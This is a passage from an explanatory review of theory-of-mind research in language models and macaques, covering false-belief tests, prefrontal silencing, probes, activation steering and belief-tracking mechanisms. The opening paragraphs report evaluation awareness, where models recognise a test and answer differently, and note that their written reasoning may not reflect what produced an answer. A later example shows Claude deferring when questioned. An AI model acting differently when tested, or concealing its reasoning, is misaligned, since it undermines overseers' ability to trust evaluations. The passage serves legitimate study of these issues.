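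Another threat is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested, even if the particular item is new, and responds differently for that reason. De Haan and colleagues found that models sometimes noted in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. Claude did so with the story about the flower on the suitcase, and then gave the classic answer. The researchers doubt that this recognition explains the models' general improvement, because the models also improved on other kinds of task. But it may explain particular answers, since a model that recognizes the test can give the expected answer without following the story. Its behaviour in tests may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

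A model may recognize that it is taking a false-belief test. Researchers never had to consider this with apes and infants, who don't know what such a test is. A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it recognized the test, but de Haan and colleagues note that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, so a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Tasks that look like ordinary work, such as the negotiations, should reduce the problem, though researchers can't be sure that they remove it.

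### When people fail too

Defenders of the models reply that people make mistakes on these tasks too. In Slater and colleagues' study, people were on average less successful than GPT-5 at producing false beliefs, even after the researchers excluded those who failed the simple tasks. Li and colleagues note that human negotiators are also known to miss issues on which both sides agree. Nobody concludes from such mistakes that people lack a theory of mind. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do in principle, from performance, what they manage on a given occasion. De Haan and colleagues argue that earlier models already had most of the competence, and that reasoning has helped models use it more reliably.

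In one example, Claude without reasoning first answered that a man who had put toys in a box and written "nike shoes" on it would believe it contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. The first answer could have been a lapse in performance rather than a lack of ability. But asking someone to explain an answer often implies that the answer is wrong, and Claude's reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right to question it. Asking Claude to explain its correct answers would show how often it abandons those too.

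Ullman compares the altered stories to a hard multiplication problem. If a machine can multiply 5 by 5 but fails completely on 213 times 261, it has probably memorized small products without learning how to multiply. The comparison is useful, but plenty of people who can multiply would also get 213 times 261 wrong in their heads, so the kind of mistake matters. Someone who forgets to carry a digit still gets an answer close to the correct one, 55,593, while someone who has only memorized a table has no reason to get close.

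Belief stories allow a similar check. Lapses of attention should produce errors in both directions, more errors in longer stories, and at worst a score near chance. Llama's 28.9% on behaviour and o1-preview's 36% on true beliefs do not fit this pattern, because those models kept making the same mistake. Newer models make too few errors on short stories to classify. Researchers could collect more errors by giving many altered stories to both people and models. If people give the same answers as the models about Adu's flower, the problem is in the story. Researchers could also look inside the models to see whether information about the character's belief is present when the answer is wrong.

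## Reading and disabling the internal state in macaques and language models

To represent Sally's belief, an observer must have an internal state that varies with what she believes, and use it to predict or respond to her. Behavioural experiments test both requirements indirectly. In some subjects, researchers can also record the state, switch it off or replace it. In *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others' False-Belief-Driven Actions* (2020), Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues silenced part of the brain in monkeys that watched false-belief films. Other researchers have read and altered internal states in language models.

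### Macaques with a silenced prefrontal cortex

In an earlier looking-time task, macaques showed no expectation about where a mistaken person would search, which fits the awareness-relations account. Hayashi and colleagues instead measured anticipatory looking in eight Japanese macaques. Their three films followed the missed-move version shown to toddlers and apes. While a man is away, a toy (or, in one film, another person) moves from one box to another and then disappears.

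The monkeys more often looked first at the box where the man should expect the toy than at the other box (P = 0.001), and they looked at it for longer overall (P = 0.026). Two of them also saw films in which the man watched the toy move. These two again looked first more often at the box that matched his belief (P = 0.049), but showed no preference in how long they looked at each box.

The researchers then used a virus to put an artificial receptor into neurons of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other minds. A particular drug activates the receptor, which temporarily quiets these neurons. Five monkeys received the receptor, one on the left side only. About an hour after an injection of the drug, the region responded more weakly to films, and the monkeys watched the false-belief films again.

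| Condition | First look | Looking time |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor and drug (region silenced) | No significant bias (P = 0.45) | No significant bias (P = 0.44) |
| Drug, before the monkeys had the receptor | Towards the believed place (P = 0.0025) | Towards the believed place (P = 0.027) |
| Receptor, with salt water instead of the drug | Towards the believed place (P = 0.0016) | Towards the believed place (P = 0.040) |

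The last two rows show that neither the drug alone nor the receptor alone removed the bias. The silenced monkeys still followed moving people and objects, so they were still paying attention. They also still looked at the place where something had just hidden (P = 0.006), so they could remember a hidden object's location.

But the table compares each condition with chance, and comparing the conditions directly gives weaker evidence. In the four monkeys that had the drug both with and without the receptor, the bias in first looks differed between the two conditions (P = 0.036, a Bayes factor of at most about 3). When Hayashi and colleagues compared the silenced sessions with all the control sessions together, the P value was 0.051. Looking times did not differ significantly in either comparison. For three of the five monkeys, the silenced sessions came last, when the films were most familiar,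 although the researchers found no sign that repetition weakened the bias.

If the effect is real, macaques need this region to look where a mistaken man will search. That doesn't show what the region represents, just as needing glasses to read a novel doesn't show that the glasses represent its plot.

A simpler possibility is that the monkeys may need the prefrontal cortex to resist looking at the toy's last location, whatever they understand about the man. Every silenced session used the missed-move version of the film, where the correct box is the toy's first location and the wrong box is its last. Many toddlers are drawn to the last location in this version. Hayashi and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that, on the most economical reading, silencing impairs the first look at least when the correct box is not where the monkey remembers the toy last being.

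Silencing the region during the seen-move films, where the toy's last location is also where the man thinks it is, would test this explanation. If the region only helps monkeys resist looking at the last location, they should still look at the correct box with the region silenced. If it tracks what the man has seen, their preference for the correct box should disappear in both versions.

Recordings give some reason to favour a social function. Hayashi and colleagues cite neurons in this part of the macaque brain that distinguish the monkey's own actions from another's. In people, Mohsen Jamali and colleagues found single neurons in a similar region that carry information about others' beliefs. But the human recordings don't show what that information does, and the silencing experiment shows that a region matters but not what information it holds. In the missing experiment, researchers would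 find activity in a monkey that differs with the man's belief, then change it to the pattern for the opposite belief. The monkey should then look at the other box. Researchers can already do something like this in a language model.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a system's internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. The researchers followed each story with a statement about the milk and gave the statement two labels.

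| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True in the story | True according to Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They gave these texts to Mistral-7B, a small language model, and recorded its attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. For each head, they trained a separate probe on the list of numbers *x* that the head produced at the end of the text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true:

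p = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads could classify statements as true or false in the story. Probes on most heads could not classify them as true or false according to Noor, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

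A probe's accuracy on its training examples would mean little, because each head in Mistral-7B produces 128 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any assignment of labels to 129 examples. As a check, researchers train a second probe on arbitrary labels, for instance by shuffling the real ones. If the second probe also does well on new examples, the test is flawed, perhaps because the training and test sets contain near-copies of the same story. The useful measure is how much more accurate the first probe is than the second on new examples.

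Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, ran this control on sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Their probe used the internal state of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at each colour word to classify the colour as the believed one or the real one. It was right every time in layers 1 to 28, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance.

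The arbitrary-label control rules out memorization by the probe, but the probe may still be reading something correlated with the label, such as whether Noor saw the swap. A probe that read only this would score 50%, because in the table above Noor believes half of the statements when she sees the swap and half when she does not. If the head also carried a separate signal for whether the statement is true in the story, a linear probe could still only use a weighted sum of the two signals, which gets at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. The best heads scored higher than that, although selecting the best of about a thousand heads somewhat inflates their scores. Mistral-7B had apparently already combined what happened with what Noor saw.

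The state might still mean "this matches what Noor last saw", without any notion of belief. It also might not affect the model's answers.

Probes read others' beliefs more accurately in larger models and in models tuned to follow instructions, according to a summary of work by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Steele and colleagues add that, in Bortoletto and colleagues' work, information about reality appeared in the earliest layers and information about a character's belief only at middle depth. Bortoletto and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt could weaken the models' representations of beliefs. A poor result from one small model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that language models in general lack information about others' beliefs.

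### Changing what the probe reads

Zhu and colleagues tested whether this information affects the models' answers by altering it. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and shifting a head's activity in that direction raises the probe's confidence. The researchers shifted the activity of the most informative heads this way while Mistral-7B and another small model, DeepSeek-7B, answered questions about what characters believed.

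A probe could read the character's belief from these heads, but pushing Mistral-7B's activity along the probe's direction, towards "true according to the character", did not improve its answers. Its false-belief score went from 33% to 30%, no better than with a push in a random direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about reality overpowered the change. They then used a probe that classified both labels at once, and pushed towards "true according to the character and false in the story". The last column of the table shows the share of stories for which a model answered both versions correctly.

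| Model and direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, combined belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, combined belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

False-belief scores rose sharply in both models, but the last column shows that the two changes were different. A model that ignores what the character saw gives the same answer to both versions of a story and gets exactly one of them right. In Mistral-7B, the share of stories with exactly one right answer fell from 66% to 35%, so its answers came to depend more on what the character had seen. In DeepSeek-7B, this share rose from 46% to 61%. The push seems mainly to have given DeepSeek-7B a preference for the false-belief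 answer, much like the o1-preview model that treated nearly every story as a false-belief story. (Some of the errors were answers in the wrong format, so these shares are approximate.)

The researchers also applied the direction they had found with belief questions when the models had to predict what a character would do. Mistral-7B's false-belief score on actions rose from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a push in a random direction, and its score on both versions rose from 26% to 33%. DeepSeek-7B's score on both versions rose from 31% to 37%. These modest gains are some evidence that the same information affects predictions of behaviour as well as statements about belief.

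### How a model looks up what Bob believes

Pushing a model's activity in one direction can show that the activity affects the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches that answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out a sequence of steps the model follows, mainly in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw it being filled.

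The mechanism they describe works like a cloakroom. The attendant pins a number to the coat, gives the owner a ticket with the same number, and matches the two when the owner comes back. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model answers a question about Carla and her cup as follows:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
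2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to the label "second drink". This is the number on the coat.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the end of the prompt. This is the ticket.
4. The ticket matches the labels at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink", though not yet the word itself.
5. In layers 52 to 56, it uses "second drink" as another ticket to fetch the word "coffee".

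To test these steps, the researchers ran the model on two stories and replaced part of its activity in one with the activity from the same place in the other, the donor. The donor story had the characters and containers in the opposite order and used different drinks. Its correct answer was tea, the first drink it mentioned.

When they swapped the activity at the end of the prompt after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the true rate is very likely above 95%. The model had already retrieved the word by then, so the swap moved the word itself. When they made the same swap between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. If the swap had done nothing, the answer would have stayed "coffee", and if it had moved the donor's answer, it would have been "tea". "Beer" makes sense only if the swapped activity meant "first drink",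 which the model then looked up in the original story. An incorrect theory would have been unlikely to predict this answer.

The researchers used further swaps to locate the earlier steps. Swapping the labels attached to the two drinks made the model retrieve the other drink, most reliably when the swap was made in layers 33 to 38. They found the same mechanism in a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model.

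A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds another lookback. Prakash and colleagues took the activity from this sentence and put it into a story in which Bob could not observe Carla, and the model's answer changed from "unknown" to Carla's drink. This worked in layers 10 to 23. After layer 31, they could produce the same change by replacing only the activity at the question and answer. Between those layers, they had to replace the activity in both places, as expected if the model matches information stored in one with information stored in the other. They could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, but think it is the label of the character Bob observes.

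This is a much more detailed account than anyone has for an animal, but most of it does not concern false beliefs. Bob and Carla handle different containers, and each either knows what is in a container or doesn't know, so neither is ever wrong about one. When Bob has filled the bottle himself, asking what he believes it contains is much like asking what he put in it. The main experiments therefore explain how a model tracks who did what and who had access to a fact, which is the knowledge–ignorance distinction.

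Prakash and colleagues also tested stories like the one about Noor, which include false beliefs. When they replaced the model's activity at the sentence about what the character saw, its answer changed from one kind of milk to the other, in a similar sequence of layers. They call this evidence preliminary. The model stored the information in different directions of its activity for the two sets of stories, so it seems to use a similar procedure but not the same code for both. None of the three models consistently solved the stories about who could observe whom when there were three characters and three containers.

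### Belief or only what was visible

At least one of the altered states in these models, the one at "Bob can observe Carla's actions", encodes whose actions Bob could see. The model combines this with other information only later. If every state that researchers altered were of this kind, the results would show that the model tracks visibility and that its answers depend on it, but not that it has a state representing the resulting belief.

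Steele and colleagues provide the best test so far, because their sentences present a character's belief in two ways. Some state it, for example that Anna believes the cup is blue. Others describe two people painting the cup and say which of them Carol sees, so the model has to infer her belief. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer changed in about 99% of cases. When a sentence stated the belief, adding a clause about what the character saw almost never changed the answer.

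The researchers then searched for the part of the model's activity that determined which colour it gave, separately for each kind of sentence. Swapping this part between two sentences swapped the answers. The part found with stated beliefs also worked on inferred beliefs, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of its usual effect in models without instruction tuning. A record of who was visible to whom could not produce this result, because the stated beliefs involved no seeing. The state encodes what the character thinks, whether the belief is stated or inferred. It therefore passes a small version of Buckner's test, because two kinds of cue lead to the same state.

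But the same state holds a colour without marking it as a belief. In sentences that give both a believed and a real colour, exchanging this state changed answers about reality almost as effectively as answers about belief. Steele and colleagues found that a separate part of the activity at the end of the question, which they call a router, determines whether the model reports the believed or the real colour. They took a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour and replaced the router's activity with activity from a sentence about someone's belief that a different object was a different colour. In every case, the model then gave Anna's believed colour, blue, rather than the colour from the other sentence.

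This result complicates the distinction between information that is present and information that is used. The probe at the colour word could perfectly distinguish beliefs from reality, but the part of the activity there that controls the answer is the same for both. Relying on the probe would therefore have meant intervening in the wrong place. The information at the colour word may still have a use, because the router has to locate the believed colour and a mark on that word would help. Deleting only that mark would show whether the router depends on it.

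Denis Sutter and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that swap experiments can mislead, because a sufficiently flexible search can find activity whose replacement changes the answer even if the model does not normally use it that way. Steele and colleagues restricted their search to linear directions. They also removed the router from the model's processing without replacing it. In OLMo-2, this reduced the share of belief questions answered with the believed colour from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the router is the counterpart of silencing the macaques' prefrontal cortex, but it targets a far smaller part of the system and has a much larger effect.

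It is harder to show that the router is specific to minds. The router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does not depend on one verb. But Steele and colleagues report elsewhere that models use the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and other times. The router may therefore be a general way of separating what is true from what is true according to a person, a story or some other source. The photograph task that Bloom and German discuss requires a similar separation, and older children with autism pass it but still fail the belief task. Researchers could compare routers for photographs and beliefs in the same way as those for beliefs and reality, by testing each on the other's questions and removing each in turn.

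For simple sentences, the colour and the router together meet the modest definition used here, even if the router is general. They do not show that the model understands how beliefs lead to action, because its only task was to name a colour.

### How far each subject can be opened

The macaque and the language models have nearly opposite strengths.

| What would help answer the question | Macaques | Language models with public weights |
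|---|---|---|
| Read a state that varies with the other's belief | Not part of the silencing study | Yes, with probes |
| Remove it | Only by silencing a whole region | Yes, a narrow part of the activity |
| Replace it with the state for a different belief | Not yet | Yes |
| Change how the other acquired the belief | Needs new films and many trials | Easy, by rewriting the sentence |
| Show an effect on predicted action | Yes, in anticipatory looks | Modest effects in two small models |

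The macaque result is more relevant to prediction, because a monkey that looks at a box before the man reaches is anticipating what he will do. The models mostly answered questions about beliefs, and some models can state a belief without using it to predict behaviour. A better experiment would swap the router or the colour and ask which cup Anna will pick up when she wants a blue one. If her predicted choice changed along with her stated belief, that would be strong evidence that the state matters for more than questions containing the word "thinks".

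Researchers can also return a language model, unlike a macaque, to an earlier stage of development and disable the same components there. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies attention heads involved in belief questions in Pythia-1B, a small model with saved copies from many stages of training. Between 2,000 and 143,000 training steps, the effect of disabling these heads rose and fell with the abilities they support.

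With infants and apes, researchers are mostly limited to behaviour and to measurements that don't alter the brain. Outsiders face a similar limit with the most capable language models, because the owners don't release the weights needed to alter a model's internal state. The best behavioural evidence that a model uses what others have seen comes from GPT-5, which arranged events to produce false beliefs, but the swap experiments used smaller or older models answering much simpler questions. OpenAI could run the same experiments on GPT-5 while it arranges such events.
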